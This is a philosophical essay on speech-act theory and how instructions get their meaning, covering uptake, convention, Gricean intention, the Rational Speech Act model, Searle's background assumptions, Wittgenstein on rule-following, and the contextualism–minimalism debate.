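Cohen and Searle each face a difficulty with "I order you to leave." Cohen has to say either that the second bystander did give the officer an order, or that the sentence changes its meaning with the speaker's job. Searle can say that the bystander only attempted an order, but then success depends on an authority that the words can't supply. Searle's view also raises a problem for the requirement that all illocutionary acts have uptake. If telling somebody to leave is already such an act, then an officer whom nobody hears hasn't told anybody to leave. Alston, who followed Searle's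 terminology, gave up the requirement.

The grammar of "I order you to leave" creates a difficulty for Reiland. The sentence has the form of a statement, while "Leave" is an imperative, so on this account the officer performs a different locutionary act with each. In saying "I order you to leave", the officer says that an order is taking place and thereby gives it. Reiland still needs to explain how saying that an order is taking place can bring it about. Austin's conditions are a natural place to look, because they explain why the officer gives an order by saying this and the bystander does not.

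### Kukla's factory manager

*Performative Force, Convention, and Discursive Injustice* (Kukla, 2014) describes a speaker who has the right standing but whose listeners fail to recognise it. Celia is a floor manager in a factory and has the authority to give the workers orders. When she tries to, they hear requests and think they are free to refuse, because they aren't used to women having authority in a male-dominated workplace. Kukla concludes that Celia has in fact made a request.

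Kukla calls this *discursive injustice*. It happens when members of a disadvantaged group systematically can't perform a speech act they are entitled to perform. In the cases that interest Kukla most, they instead perform a different one that weakens their position further. Kukla doesn't think other speakers fully control the force of their words either. Someone who asks a dinner companion "Do you think we should get married?" may learn from the answer whether it was a proposal, a joke or the start of a conversation about the future.

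McDonald thinks listeners can make a speaker's act succeed or fail but can't turn it into a different act. On this view, Celia tried to give an order and the workers prevented her. Philosophers who don't require uptake, such as Kent Bach and Robert Harnish, can say instead that Celia gave an order that the workers misunderstood and ignored. Bianchi (2021), in *Discursive Injustice*, also objects to the role Kukla gives to uptake, and argues that speakers like Celia suffer a failure of communication.

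McDonald first argues against Kukla by predicting what the workers would say if they learned that Celia had meant to give an order. They would probably say that they had misunderstood her, or that she had tried to do something she had no right to do, but they would hardly insist that she had made a request. In case the workers are just deferring to their boss, McDonald also imagines Celia saying "Walk my dog" to a friend, who takes it as a request and declines. If the friend then learns that it was supposed to be an order, she may well be indignant, but she will accept that Celia was trying to give one. McDonald hasn't surveyed anyone, but the predictions seem right.

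The 1952 case of Derek Bentley and Christopher Craig supports the same conclusion. The two teenagers tried to burgle a London warehouse. When a police officer told Craig to hand over his gun, Bentley shouted "Let him have it, Chris!" Craig opened fire and killed another officer soon afterwards. The case against Bentley depended partly on whether he had told Craig to shoot or to surrender the gun. Bentley was hanged, and a court quashed his conviction in 1998. McDonald notes that the dispute is arguably more about what Bentley told Craig to do than about force. Even so, it would be alarming if Craig's interpretation could settle what Bentley had done.

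McDonald's second argument is that speakers create obligations through speech by an act of will, so they can't do it by accident. If a listener's mistake could turn Celia's words into a different act, she would be using a power she never meant to use. In an apparent counterexample, British recruiting officers used to give drunk men a shilling in taverns, and a man who took it had legally committed himself to military service, whether he realised it or not. McDonald sets this case aside because it depends on a legal convention and the argument is only about ordinary conversation. But Celia's authority comes from her job, so it isn't clear that her orders are ordinary conversation either.

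The third argument is political. If Kukla is right, disadvantaged people will constantly perform acts they didn't intend, and will have so little control that they barely count as agents. That would be grim, but it wouldn't show that the theory is false.

If the workers' reaction makes Celia's words a request, the workers understood her correctly, and she has no grounds for telling them otherwise.

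McDonald's own view also has a problem. If uptake is necessary, a woman whose partner doesn't recognise her refusal of sex hasn't refused. McDonald accepts this but points out that she hasn't consented either, so he has no right to go ahead and still wrongs her. This reply helps Celia less, because if she gave no order, the workers have no new duty to break. That is a reason to say she did give one. Her employer's rules give her the authority, and it would be odd if the workers could cancel it by failing to notice.

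In later work, Langton takes a position between Kukla's and McDonald's, suggesting that listeners can weaken an order into a request by granting the speaker less authority, but couldn't turn a greeting into a declaration of war. This is more plausible than the idea that listeners can turn any act into any other. But it treats a request as a weaker kind of order, while Kukla and the philosopher Mark Lance argue that requests give people a different kind of reason than orders do. According to *Varieties of Uptake*, McDonald's later work (2022) treats force as something that speaker and listener negotiate.

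### Strawson's objection

Austin held that all illocutionary acts are conventional. Strawson agrees about verdicts and umpires' decisions, but argues that telling a skater "The ice over there is very thin" can be a warning without following any convention except the ones that give the words their meaning. "Don't go" can be an entreaty because of the speaker's situation, manner and intention. Kneeling with raised arms is a conventional way to entreat, but people can entreat without it. Strawson compares the view that every illocutionary act must follow a convention to supposing that every love affair must follow the *Roman de la Rose*, a medieval poem about courtship.

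Most everyday requests don't seem to follow a conventional procedure. Someone with a suitcase in each hand who looks at a stranger and says "The door?" has made a request, but it is hard to say what procedure they followed. Austin once said that such acts are conventional in the sense that speakers could make them explicit, as in "I warn you that the ice is thin." Strawson replies that this only makes them capable of being conventional. On his account, which adapts an idea from Grice, they have in common an intention that the speaker wants the listener to recognise.

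Strawson admits that orders fit this account less easily than entreaties. Someone who gives an order also intends the listener to recognise that certain social rules apply and that disobedience may have consequences. Further along the scale, an umpire who calls "Out!" in the right circumstances puts the batsman out, but a spectator who shouts it doesn't. The umpire's call always takes effect as long as nobody breaks the rules, whereas the skater can ignore the warning. An order seems to have something of both, since the officer's words can put the bystander under an obligation to leave even if the bystander doesn't move.

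One conventionalist reply, which Kissine traces to Searle, is that the conventions of the language are enough, because a sentence's literal meaning determines its force. But "I'll come to your party" is normally a promise, and a speaker can cancel the promise by adding "I can't promise, though." The philosopher Ruth Millikan understands convention more loosely, as a pattern people keep repeating because it works often enough. Mentioning a danger to warn somebody could be such a pattern. This accounts for the skater example, but it makes the claim that force is conventional much weaker than Austin's.

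Conventionalists can also point to problems with using intentions to explain force. Kissine cites evidence that children recognise the force of what people say to them before they are three, but can't attribute beliefs about other people's beliefs until they are seven. If so, small children can't be recognising force by working through the layers of intention that Strawson describes.

Kissine's other example is a boss who needs a letter written and orders an employee to write it. She knows that he usually disobeys, and she plans to use his disobedience as a reason to fire him. She isn't trying to get him to write the letter, but she has still given him an order. Her position in the company explains why her words count as an order better than any intention to make him act.

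## The view that an instruction means what its speaker intends

*Intentionalists* hold that what people mean by an utterance depends on what they intend the listener to understand. This lets them explain orders that the speaker doesn't want obeyed. For example, a boss might order her employee to write a letter while hoping that he won't. She still intends him to think that she wants it written, and her plan fails if he takes her words as a joke.

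### Intending to be understood

Paul Grice began this line of thought in his 1957 paper "Meaning". He distinguished what a sentence means in general from what a person means by it on a particular occasion, which philosophers call *speaker meaning*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice*, he thought the speaker's intentions alone determine speaker meaning.

For Grice, a person means something by an act only if the act relies on someone else recognizing what that person wants. In his example, someone who wants a greedy man to leave the room could throw a banknote out of the window for him to chase, or could point to the door. Only the person who points means anything by it, because only pointing relies on the man seeing that he is wanted out of the room.

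Harris, in *Intention Recognition as the Mechanism of Human Communication*, quotes a more exact version of Grice's analysis. For an instruction, it comes to three intentions. The speaker intends:

- the listener to do something;
- the listener to recognise that the speaker intends this;
- the listener to do it on the basis of that recognition.

On this view, a manager who says "Don't send any messages" intends the assistant to keep quiet, to recognize that intention, and to keep quiet as a result. A manager who just blocks the assistant's account gets the same silence without giving an instruction.

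Searle objected that recognising an intention isn't enough to produce the effects Grice had in mind, since an assistant can understand the manager perfectly and post anyway. Bach and Harnish (1979), in *Linguistic Communication and Speech Acts*, accept the point and restrict communicative intentions to those that a listener fulfils merely by recognising them. On their definition, someone who requests an action intends the listener to take the utterance as a reason to think that the speaker wants the listener to do it and intends the listener to do it because of that desire. Once the listener recognises this intention, the request succeeds as communication, even if the listener refuses.

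The same idea resolves the case of the boss. She intends her employee to take her words as a reason to think she wants a letter, but the definition doesn't require her to want one. An order would presumably differ from a request because she offers her authority, and not just her wishes, as the reason to comply.

In *Intention and commitment in speech acts*, Harris (2019) gives a simpler account, on which a person who makes a request intends the listener to form an intention. One piece of evidence is that people can give instructions with a back-up, as in "Arrive on time. If you don't, come in quietly through the back door." Statements don't allow this, so nobody can sensibly say that a digit is 7 and then add that if it isn't, it's 8. Harris thinks this is because a person can reasonably intend something while planning for failure, but can't reasonably believe something while holding a back-up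 belief. This seems right, though the boss example is harder for Harris's account to handle than for Bach and Harnish's, because she would rather her employee didn't even form the intention to write.

For Harris, recognising what a speaker intends gives listeners a reason to comply if they want to please the speaker or accept the speaker's authority over them. Authority then helps explain why people obey, whereas for Austin it was part of what made the words an order. Like Strawson, Harris treats marriages and court verdicts as matters of convention.

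The evidence about children counts less against Grice's analysis than it once seemed to. Children under four fail spoken tests of whether they can work out what other people believe, but Harris cites newer tests without speech that toddlers and even infants seem to pass. Children also learn to handle indirect requests later than direct ones, deception later than that, and irony later still, as one would expect if communication depended on working out other people's mental states. But it is easier to work out what somebody believes than what they intend one to recognise about their intentions. The new results narrow the gap between what small children can do and what Grice's analysis requires, but I doubt that they close it.

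People seem able to communicate without shared conventions. In *Speech-Act Theory*, Harris and McKinney describe the philosopher T. M. Scanlon's example of two hunters from tribes that have never met, who stand on opposite banks of a river. Each has accidentally thrown a weapon across. Scanlon thinks they could agree to return the weapons without a word in common. Harris and McKinney add that if nobody could communicate without conventions, it would be hard to explain how conventions arose or how children learn them.

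### How "Can you pass the salt?" becomes a request

Taken literally, this sentence is a question about an ability, but a dinner guest who answers "Yes" and carries on eating has missed the request. Searle's *Indirect speech acts* (1975) sets out ten steps by which a listener could get from the question to the request. The table paraphrases the steps and adds what each one rests on.

| Step | What the listener works out | What the step rests on |
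|---|---|---|
| 1 | The speaker has asked whether I can pass the salt. | A shared language |
| 2 | The speaker is cooperating, so the question has some point. | A shared expectation about conversation |
| 3 | The speaker has no theoretical interest in my ability to pass salt. | Shared knowledge of the setting |
| 4 | The speaker probably knows that I can. | What both can see: the salt is within my reach |
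| 5 | So the speaker is probably doing more than asking. | Steps 1 to 4, and the shared knowledge in them |
| 6 | A request makes sense only if the listener can do the thing requested. | Shared knowledge of how requests work |
| 7 | A "yes" would mean that a request for the salt meets this condition. | Steps 1 and 6 |
| 8 | People at dinner use salt and pass it to one another. | Shared knowledge of customs |
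| 9 | So the speaker has alluded to a condition on a request that the speaker probably wants me to carry out. | Steps 7 and 8 |
| 10 | I can see no other plausible point, so the speaker is probably requesting the salt. | Steps 5 and 9 |

Searle regards step 4 as helpful but not essential. Changing step 3 matters more. If a physiotherapist puts a salt cellar in front of a patient with an injured shoulder and asks the same question, the physiotherapist wants to know whether the patient can pass it, and the derivation stops.

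People at dinner don't seem to go through ten steps to understand a request for the salt. Bach and Harnish reply that listeners still make the inference, but that precedent has compressed it. People have used "Can you" to make requests so often that listeners go straight to the conclusion. Others think a habit this strong is a fact about the language. Lepore and Stone, in *Explicit Indirection*, warn against assuming that our judgments about such sentences simply reflect reasoning about the speaker. The use of "please" supports the view that the language itself plays a part. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that "Can you pass the salt, please?" can only be a request, and it is hard to see why the grammar would allow "please" if the sentence were only a question.

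Elsewhere Lepore and Stone argue that much more of communication is conventional than philosophers had thought. Harris (2016), in *Intentionalism versus The New Conventionalism*, allows that they may be right about many of their examples but denies that the general conclusion follows. Harris seems right. Convention may well explain why we understand "Can you pass the salt?" as a request, but it can't explain how a stranger understands "The door?" from someone carrying two suitcases.

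The philosopher Rod Bertolet doubts that there is a second speech act to explain. In his view, the speaker asks a question that reveals a wish for the salt, and a helpful listener passes it. Whether he is right makes little difference to the person holding the salt, but it matters more when somebody later asks whether the speaker gave an instruction, as an employee might if the boss had only remarked that the office looked untidy.

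### A listener who reasons about a speaker

Speakers also choose how much to say. In an example from Harris, friends who regularly buy each other drinks can ask for one by pointing at the bar and miming a sip, whereas people without that habit need a whole sentence. The *rational speech act* model turns this sort of reasoning into arithmetic. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, set out its three layers, where *u* is a wording and *s* is what the speaker may be trying to get across:

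L₀(*s* | *u*) ∝ P₀(*s*) · ⟦*u*⟧(*s*)

S₁(*u* | *s*) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(*s* | *u*) − C(*u*)])

L₁(*s* | *u*) ∝ P₁(*s*) · S₁(*u* | *s*)

The sign ∝ means "in proportion to", so the results still need scaling to add up to 1. L₀ is an imaginary listener who takes words literally. The term ⟦*u*⟧(*s*) is 1 if the wording fits *s* and 0 if it doesn't. P₀ is usually the same for every *s*, because this listener usually starts with no favourite. S₁ is a speaker who prefers wordings that would lead the literal listener to the right *s*, but also weighs the cost C(*u*) of each wording. The higher α is, the more reliably the speaker picks the best wording. L₁, the listener the model is meant to describe, works out how likely the speaker would have been to choose these words for each *s*, and multiplies that by the *prior* P₁(*s*), which is how likely each *s* seemed before anyone spoke.

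Suppose a speaker can use only one word to pick out one of three objects, a blue square, a blue circle or a green square, and says "blue". The literal listener considers the two blue objects equally likely. But a speaker who wanted the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, while no single word picks out the blue square. If the words are equally easy to say and α is 1, L₁ gives the blue square a probability of 60%.

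Scontras and colleagues' example concerns objects. To apply the model to an instruction, let *s* be what the manager intends to forbid. Suppose the manager wants either nothing sent in the channel or nothing sent to anyone. Suppose also that the manager can choose from three wordings, and that a wording fits an intention if people could naturally read it as forbidding exactly that. "Don't send any messages" then fits both intentions, because "any" may cover every message or only those in the channel.

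*An Incremental Iterated Response Model of Pragmatics* (2018) mentions the option of giving longer wordings higher costs. In the table, every three extra words add 0.69 to the cost, which halves a wording's appeal when α is 1. The last two columns give the chance that a manager with each intention would choose that wording.

| Wording | Cost | L₀: channel only | L₀: anyone | S₁, if the manager means the channel | S₁, if the manager means anyone |
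|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Don't send any messages" | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| "Don't send any messages in the channel" | 0.69 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| "Don't send any messages to anyone, not even to me" | 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |

If the manager means the channel, the short wording scores 0.5 because a literal listener would have to guess between the two meanings. The clearer wording scores 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, so the manager is equally likely to use either. If the manager means anyone, the short wording still scores 0.5, but the clearer wording scores only 1 × 0.25 = 0.25, so the manager has a two in three chance of using the short wording.

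Now the assistant hears "Don't send any messages." If both intentions seemed equally likely beforehand, the scores are 0.5 × 0.50 = 0.25 for a ban covering only the channel and 0.5 × 0.67 = 0.33 for a ban covering everyone. Scaled to add up to 100%, these become 43% and 57%, so the assistant should lean towards the total ban. That ban takes more words to spell out, so a manager who wants it is more likely to use the short instruction.

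But the manager has just asked for a list of customer comments and presumably wants to receive it. Suppose this makes the channel-only intention 80% likely before the manager mentions messages. The scores become 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.40 for that intention and 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13 for the other, or 75% and 25%. The channel-only reading is now the more likely one, although the words are the same, and it is more likely whenever its prior is above 57%.

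These costs are invented, and the first result depends on them. If both longer wordings had the same cost, the assistant would keep its prior unchanged. The example also assumes that the short sentence can literally mean a ban on the channel alone. Someone who thinks "any messages" literally covers every message would put a 0 there, and the assistant would then reject the narrower reading unless it had been certain of it beforehand. Researchers have changed the model to allow for speakers who don't mean their words literally. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), for instance, replaces the speaker's test of literal truth with a test of what the norms of the speech act permit.

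The model shows how a listener could combine words with background knowledge, but not where the 80% comes from. Bach and Harnish similarly admit that their own account can't predict which shared beliefs a listener will use. Experiments are needed to find out whether real listeners arrive at the right prior.

### When words and intentions come apart

Suppose the manager meant to say "Don't delete any messages" but said "send" instead of "delete" by mistake. The assistant sends nothing, but deletes an old thread to tidy up. The manager meant to prevent this, but it would be unfair to call it disobedience.

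An intentionalist can reply that the word "meaning" covers several different things. Neale, in *Paul Grice and the Philosophy of Language*, credits Grice with distinguishing what a sentence means, what the speaker said in uttering it, and what the speaker meant. The manager meant something about deleting but used a sentence about sending, and the assistant misunderstood through no fault of their own. Harris thinks any good theory must allow for such failures. For example, a driver may take "you mustn't park here" as a command when the speaker was describing the local bylaws.

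I think this reply is right about what the manager meant. But the assistant may also want to know what they can be held responsible for, and for that question the words the manager used seem to matter more than the ones the manager had in mind.

In Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass*, Humpty Dumpty says that by "glory" he means "a nice knock-down argument", because his words mean whatever he chooses. If a speaker's intentions fix meaning, it seems the manager could instruct the assistant to water the plants by saying "Don't send any messages".

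The usual reply is that people can't intend what they believe to be impossible. To mean something in Grice's sense, the manager has to intend the assistant to recognise what is meant, and a sane manager knows that nobody could tell from that sentence that it was about the plants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a less extreme example, in which a dinner guest remarks on the fine weather and privately intends it as a request for the salt. Unless the guest does something to make that intention plain, the guest hasn't requested anything.

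The reply does not cover the manager who is deluded enough to expect the assistant to understand. An intentionalist can say that this manager does mean the plants but fails to communicate it, or can add a condition, as the Encyclopedia does, that the audience must have a realistic chance of discerning the intention. Bianchi (2013), in *How to do things with recorded words*, similarly defends a "weak" intentionalism for written and recorded messages, in which the relevant context is the one the speaker intended, but only within limits. The added condition seems sensible for instructions, since people have to act on them, but it makes what a manager can instruct depend partly on what the assistant can work out.

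Searle raises a related objection in *What is a speech act?* (1965). An American soldier captured by Italian troops wants them to think he is German. The only German he knows is a line of poetry about a land where lemon trees bloom, so he recites it, hoping they know no German. Searle thinks it would be absurd to say that the soldier meant "I am a German soldier" by those words, and concludes that Grice neglects the rules of the language. One reply is that the soldier is closer to the man with the banknote, because he wants the Italians to treat his speaking German as evidence that he is German. This reply fails if he hopes they will take the line to be German for "I am a German soldier". A Gricean then has to say that he meant this even though it isn't what the words mean.

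### When there is no intention to find

Suppose a committee of five, rather than a manager, votes unanimously to issue the ban on messages. Two members want the channel kept quiet, two want nobody to contact anybody, and the fifth has no view and votes yes only so that the meeting can end. Neither reading has majority support, even though all five members voted for the wording.

Harris's account of joint action offers a partial answer. He borrows from the philosopher Michael Bratman the idea that people who do something together share an intention and also intend that their individual plans fit together. Two people baking a cake need matching ideas about who handles the wet ingredients and who handles the dry ones, but they can want the cake for different reasons. Four of the committee's members want the channel quiet, and the fifth has gone along with it, so it is reasonable to say that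 the committee intended the channel to be quiet. Their plans for private messages don't fit together, so the committee had no intention about private messages.

This seems more honest than picking one member's intention and calling it the committee's. But an assistant who wants to email a customer still has to decide whether to do so. Saying that the members intended whatever their words would mean to a sensible reader would settle more cases, but people who study sentences and readers would then have to work out what that meaning is. Legislatures, with hundreds of members, raise the same difficulty on a larger scale.

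A single speaker can also have no view about a particular case. The manager who banned messages probably wasn't thinking about fires, so it is unclear how the manager's intentions could permit the assistant to raise the alarm.

One reply is that people can intend to rule something out without having thought of it. Ludwig Wittgenstein imagined being told to show some children a game and teaching them to gamble with dice. The person who asked can truthfully say "I didn't mean that sort of game", even if they never thought of dice. Harris's picture of planning suggests why. Speakers intend to communicate as a means to something else they already intend, just as somebody says "buy me a drink" to get a drink. The manager wanted silence so that the office would run smoothly. Letting the building burn down would defeat that larger plan, so the manager didn't mean to forbid the alarm.

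This is convincing for the fire, because the manager's other aims all support the same action, but it is less convincing when those aims conflict. Suppose that during the search an important customer asks an urgent question in the channel and only the assistant knows the answer. The manager wants both a quiet channel and happy customers, and has never had to choose between them.

An intentionalist might ask what the manager would have said if somebody had raised the case beforehand. But Grice's analysis concerns intentions that speakers actually have and want listeners to recognise, and this one is hypothetical. The manager's answer may also depend on how the question is worded. The manager might say no to both "Should we keep an important customer waiting?" and "Can people post during the search?", even though the two answers conflict in this case.

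The rational speech act model doesn't help either, since it divides probability among intentions the manager might have, and in this case the manager has none. An intentionalist can accept this and say the instruction doesn't cover the customer's question. The assistant can still make a good guess about what would please the manager, but that is a guess about what to do, not about what the manager meant.

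## The view that every instruction relies on unstated assumptions

The manager who banned messages never thought about an important customer with an urgent question. John Searle argued that even the most careful speaker would leave gaps like this. In *Literal Meaning* (1978), he imagines going into a restaurant determined to say exactly what he means, and ordering a medium-rare hamburger with ketchup and mustard but not much relish. The waiter brings it inside a cubic yard of solid plastic that only a jackhammer could break. In another version, the hamburger is a mile wide, and the staff smash down a wall to slide one edge of it in.

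Searle thinks the staff haven't obeyed the order in either case. Yet the customer said exactly and literally what he meant, and used no ambiguous words. Searle concludes that a sentence's literal meaning determines what counts as compliance only relative to assumptions the sentence doesn't express, which he calls *background assumptions*. Some concern institutions, such as restaurants and money. It is hard to see what would count as obeying the same words if a new president added them to the oath of office.

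Recanati (2002), in *The limits of expressibility*, quotes more ordinary examples from Searle's later work. Someone who stabs the grass with a knife when told to cut it, or runs over a cake with a lawnmower when told to cut that, hasn't obeyed. Searle denies that "cut" has two meanings here. People know how to cut each thing because they know what we do with lawns and cakes. If told to cut the sand, Searle would understand every word and still not know what to do. The background can also change what counts as cutting grass, since a firm that sells instant lawns might want its workers to slice the grass into strips.

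### Why adding clauses doesn't finish the job

The customer could add "and don't encase it in plastic, and no mile-wide hamburgers, please." Searle gives two reasons why this won't help. One is that the customer would never know when to stop. In a later version of the example, which Recanati also quotes, Searle orders a steak and takes for granted that nobody will petrify it, deliver it to his house, stuff it into his pockets or spread it over his head.

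The other reason is that each new clause needs background assumptions of its own. A waiter could comply with "don't encase it in plastic" by using concrete. A more cautious waiter might refuse to wrap a takeaway hamburger in cling film, even though the customer wouldn't mind. Searle makes the point with "Shut the door." Suppose the listener cuts the door, frame and hinges out of the wall, stands them in the middle of the room and clicks the door shut. We could try to prevent this by specifying that the frame must be in a wall of the room. But then we need assumptions about what counts as a room with a frame in its wall. In Searle's example, the listener could swallow the wall with the door in it, and shut the door by digesting it.

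Even a single sentence may have no fixed list of assumptions, because an assumption that seems necessary in one setting can be unnecessary in another. Searle's example is "The cat is on the mat." If a cat and a mat are floating in deep space, neither is above the other, so it is unclear whether the cat is on the mat. The sentence therefore seems to assume gravity. But suppose passengers strapped into a spaceship watch pairs of cats and mats drift past the window, some with the cat on top, as seen from their seats, and others with the mat on top. A passenger can say "The cat is on the mat" about one of these pairs and be literally right, without any gravity.

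These examples prove less than they may seem to. Searle admits that it is hard to trust anyone's intuitions about such weird cases. He argues that we can't list the assumptions sentence by sentence, but leaves open whether somebody could in principle write down everything people take for granted in using language. He also accepts that sentences have literal meanings, comparing them to motion, which is real even though we can describe it only relative to something else.

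An intentionalist may say that the customer's intention rules out the plastic even if his words don't. Searle replies that intentions, beliefs and expectations depend on a background too. A man who expects a hamburger hasn't gone through the ways it might arrive. Recanati thinks this comparison between intentions and sentences fails. The sentence "Cut the grass" can keep its meaning while the background determines whether the gardener should mow or slice. But an order to mow and an order to slice are different orders, so we can't hold the order fixed and vary what would count as obeying it. Recanati seems right, so the customer's order may be more definite than his sentence. It remains puzzling how the order came to exclude something that had never crossed his mind.

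### Wittgenstein on going on in the same way

An example in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) raises the same puzzle. Someone who is told "Shew the children a game" teaches them to gamble with dice, and Wittgenstein asks whether the speaker must have thought of dice in order to exclude them. He thinks people have no definition of "game" that could have ruled out gambling for the speaker. Chess, patience, tennis and ring-a-ring-a-roses resemble one another in overlapping ways, like members of a family, but no single feature common to all of them makes them games. We can draw a sharp boundary around the word for a special purpose, but we don't need one to use it.

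Even a word with a sharp definition wouldn't remove the difficulty. A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2 and checks his work on numbers up to 1000. The pupil then continues with 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. When the teacher objects, the pupil is baffled and says he went on in the same way. Perhaps he naturally understands the order as other people would understand an order to add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000, and 6 after that.

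The teacher will say that he meant the pupil to write 1002 after 1000. Wittgenstein accepts this, but takes it to mean something like "If you had asked me then, I would have said 1002." The teacher can't have thought of every step, because there are infinitely many. If he says he meant the pupil to skip one number each time, he has only given another instruction, which the pupil can also follow in his own way.

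The problem is general. Nothing on a signpost shows travellers whether to follow the pointing end or go the opposite way. Nothing in a table that pairs words with pictures shows readers that they should look straight across and not diagonally. We could add a diagram of arrows to show how to read the table, but people would need to know how to read the arrows. Whenever we interpret a rule, we replace one set of signs with another, which people can also apply in more than one way. As Wittgenstein puts it, "any interpretation still hangs in the air along with what it interprets". It would follow that any action fits a rule on one interpretation and breaks it on another, so nobody could ever obey or disobey a rule.

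Wittgenstein thinks this conclusion is absurd and comes from assuming that people must always interpret a rule before following it. He argues that there must be a way to grasp a rule without interpreting it, which shows in what we call obeying the rule or going against it. Travellers follow signposts because they have learned to, and because there is a custom of using them. For this reason, he denies that there could be a rule that was obeyed only once, by one person. He also distinguishes obeying a rule from thinking one is obeying it.

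The appeal to custom also suggests why the customer needn't worry about the plastic. Wittgenstein remarks that he can imagine someone who always checks for an abyss behind the front door before going out, but that this gives Wittgenstein himself no reason to check. An explanation only has to prevent misunderstandings that would otherwise occur, not every one we can imagine. Extra detail can even make a request less clear. Someone who asks for "the broomstick and the brush which is fitted on to it" will probably have to explain that they want the broom.

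Searle's views are often close to Wittgenstein's, but their arguments differ. Searle argues that there are too many assumptions to state, though he allows that a complete list might enable us to apply our sentences. Wittgenstein's regress would apply even to a complete list, because the list would be one more set of signs. The regress also arises for an order as short as "Add 2", from which the teacher doesn't seem to have left anything out. Searle later moved closer to Wittgenstein. According to the Routledge encyclopedia's account of his work, he came to think of the background as a set of skills.

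Custom can't settle everything. Most waiters have never been taught about blocks of plastic, and nobody has added 2 to most numbers. Past practice is as finite as the teacher's examples. It may explain why people nearly always continue in the same way, but it doesn't show why that way is correct. It also doesn't help when people disagree. Offices have a settled practice of raising the alarm when there is smoke, but they probably have none for dealing with urgent customers during a quiet hour.

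### Travis and the painted leaves

The philosopher Charles Travis argues that, even in ordinary cases, a sentence can be true on one occasion and false on another without its words changing meaning. In his example, Pia has a Japanese maple with russet leaves. She thinks leaves should be green, so she paints them and says, truly, "The leaves are green now." Then a botanist phones, looking for green leaves for a study of leaf chemistry. Pia offers hers with the same words, but this time what she says is false. *Truth Conditional Pragmatics* (2020) quotes a similar passage, in which a painted leaf counts as green when people are sorting leaves by colour but perhaps not when they are trying to identify the species.

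The leaves and the meanings of the words are the same both times. Travis concludes that what would make a sentence true depends partly on the occasion of speaking, a view known as *occasion-sensitivity*. Instructions seem to work the same way. An assistant can comply with "Bring me some green leaves" by bringing painted ones if a set designer gives the instruction, but not if the botanist does. This example is better evidence than the mile-wide hamburger, because decorating and chemistry are both ordinary reasons for wanting leaves.

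### The case for a thin literal meaning

People who agree with Travis or Searle are *contextualists*. Their opponents, the *minimalists*, think that grammar and word meanings give a sentence a complete literal content, and that context is needed only for words such as "I" and "that". This content may leave out much of what the speaker wants to get across.

Cappelen and Lepore's *Radical and Moderate Pragmatics* discusses a dieter called Smith. One morning, Smith undresses and steps on the scales, which read 80 kg. A friend at work can later truly say "Smith weighs 80 kg", even though Smith is wearing a heavy overcoat and has eaten an enormous lunch. But if the friend says this when Smith is about to step into a lift that can take only another 80 kg, the statement is false, and relying on it could be fatal.

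Contextualists take this to show that the sentence "Smith weighs 80 kg" has no truth conditions of its own. Cappelen and Lepore reply that anyone who thinks the sentence is false in the lift case will also think that Smith doesn't weigh 80 kg there. So in both cases the sentence is true if and only if Smith weighs 80 kg. To refute them, a contextualist would have to describe a case in which Smith doesn't weigh 80 kg but somebody can still say literally and truly that he does, and Cappelen and Lepore know of no such case.

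Cappelen and Lepore think a sentence about Smith's weight can have truth conditions without specifying whether to weigh Smith before or after breakfast, because that question is about how to find out whether the sentence is true. If unanswered questions did show that a sentence was incomplete, nothing we added could complete it. "Steel isn't strong enough" may seem to need "to support the roof", but one can then ask for how long, in what heat and with how much steel. Searle used the endlessness of such questions to argue against literal content, while Cappelen and Lepore use it to defend literal content. If people can say true things without answering every such question, a sentence can presumably have truth conditions even when some are left unanswered.

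A contextualist can reply that anyone who describes the lift case uses "weighs 80 kg" by the standard that matters for lifts, so the sentence was bound to match the situation. Cappelen and Lepore answer that the examples then provide no evidence for contextualism. This is fair, but by the same reasoning the match provides no evidence for minimalism.

Cappelen and Lepore also accuse Travis of contradicting himself. Travis says that "The leaves are green" is true when the leaves count as green on the occasion. They reply that this is itself a general truth condition, which speakers could know just by knowing the language. They add that if the occasion always affects what counts as green, then "green" in Travis's own article covers only what counts as green there, and he can't use it to talk about other occasions. The second charge is awkward for Travis, but the first seems less serious, since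 somebody who knows only that the leaves must "count as green" still has to find out what counts as green on that occasion.

Minimalists think that thin content explains how people can pass on what others have said. A listener who knows nothing about Pia can still report that she said the leaves were green. But Cappelen and Lepore point out that reports often depart from the original words. If Professor Adams says "I failed no one", a colleague can tell a student, Mary, that Adams said he didn't fail her. Cappelen and Lepore infer that what a speaker says on an occasion can differ from the content of the sentence. This lets them accept much of what contextualists say about speakers while keeping the sentence's content fixed. However, their view gives some sentences very odd contents. "It's raining", for example, would be true whenever it is raining anywhere.

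In later work, Cappelen and Lepore argued that if contextualism were true, communication would require people to share so much that it would be fragile, which it isn't. Perini-Santos (2009), in *Does Contextualism Make Communication a Miracle?*, agrees that communication is robust but attributes this to flexible mechanisms rather than a fixed set of conditions. For example, a waiter who isn't sure what a customer wants can look at the menu, copy a colleague or ask. The linguist Daniel Wedgwood objects that Cappelen and Lepore's evidence concerns the contents of speech acts, which by their own account people needn't share perfectly. This objection seems right. Mary wanted to know whether she had passed, and she learned this from the report, although Adams's sentence didn't mention her.

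In *Explanatory roles for minimal content*, the philosopher Emma Borg (2017) argues that literal content helps to explain how far people hold speakers liable for their words. She is answering critics who call literal content redundant because listeners seem to go straight to the richer message. Suppose the assistant telephones every customer and then tells the manager, "I didn't send any messages." Most people would call this misleading but might hesitate to call it a lie. The difference is easier to explain if the sentence has a content narrower than what the assistant wanted the manager to believe. This argument is stronger than the one about communication. It also fits the earlier suggestion that an assistant who wants to know what they can be blamed for should look at the words the manager used.

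### What did the customer literally order?

Searle holds that the words have no definite compliance conditions without a background. Given the usual background, they literally require a hamburger that the customer can get at and eat, so the waiter who brings the plastic block has disobeyed. Travis would presumably ask what counts as giving somebody a hamburger on this occasion. A sculptor who used the same words to order an exhibit might be satisfied with the block.

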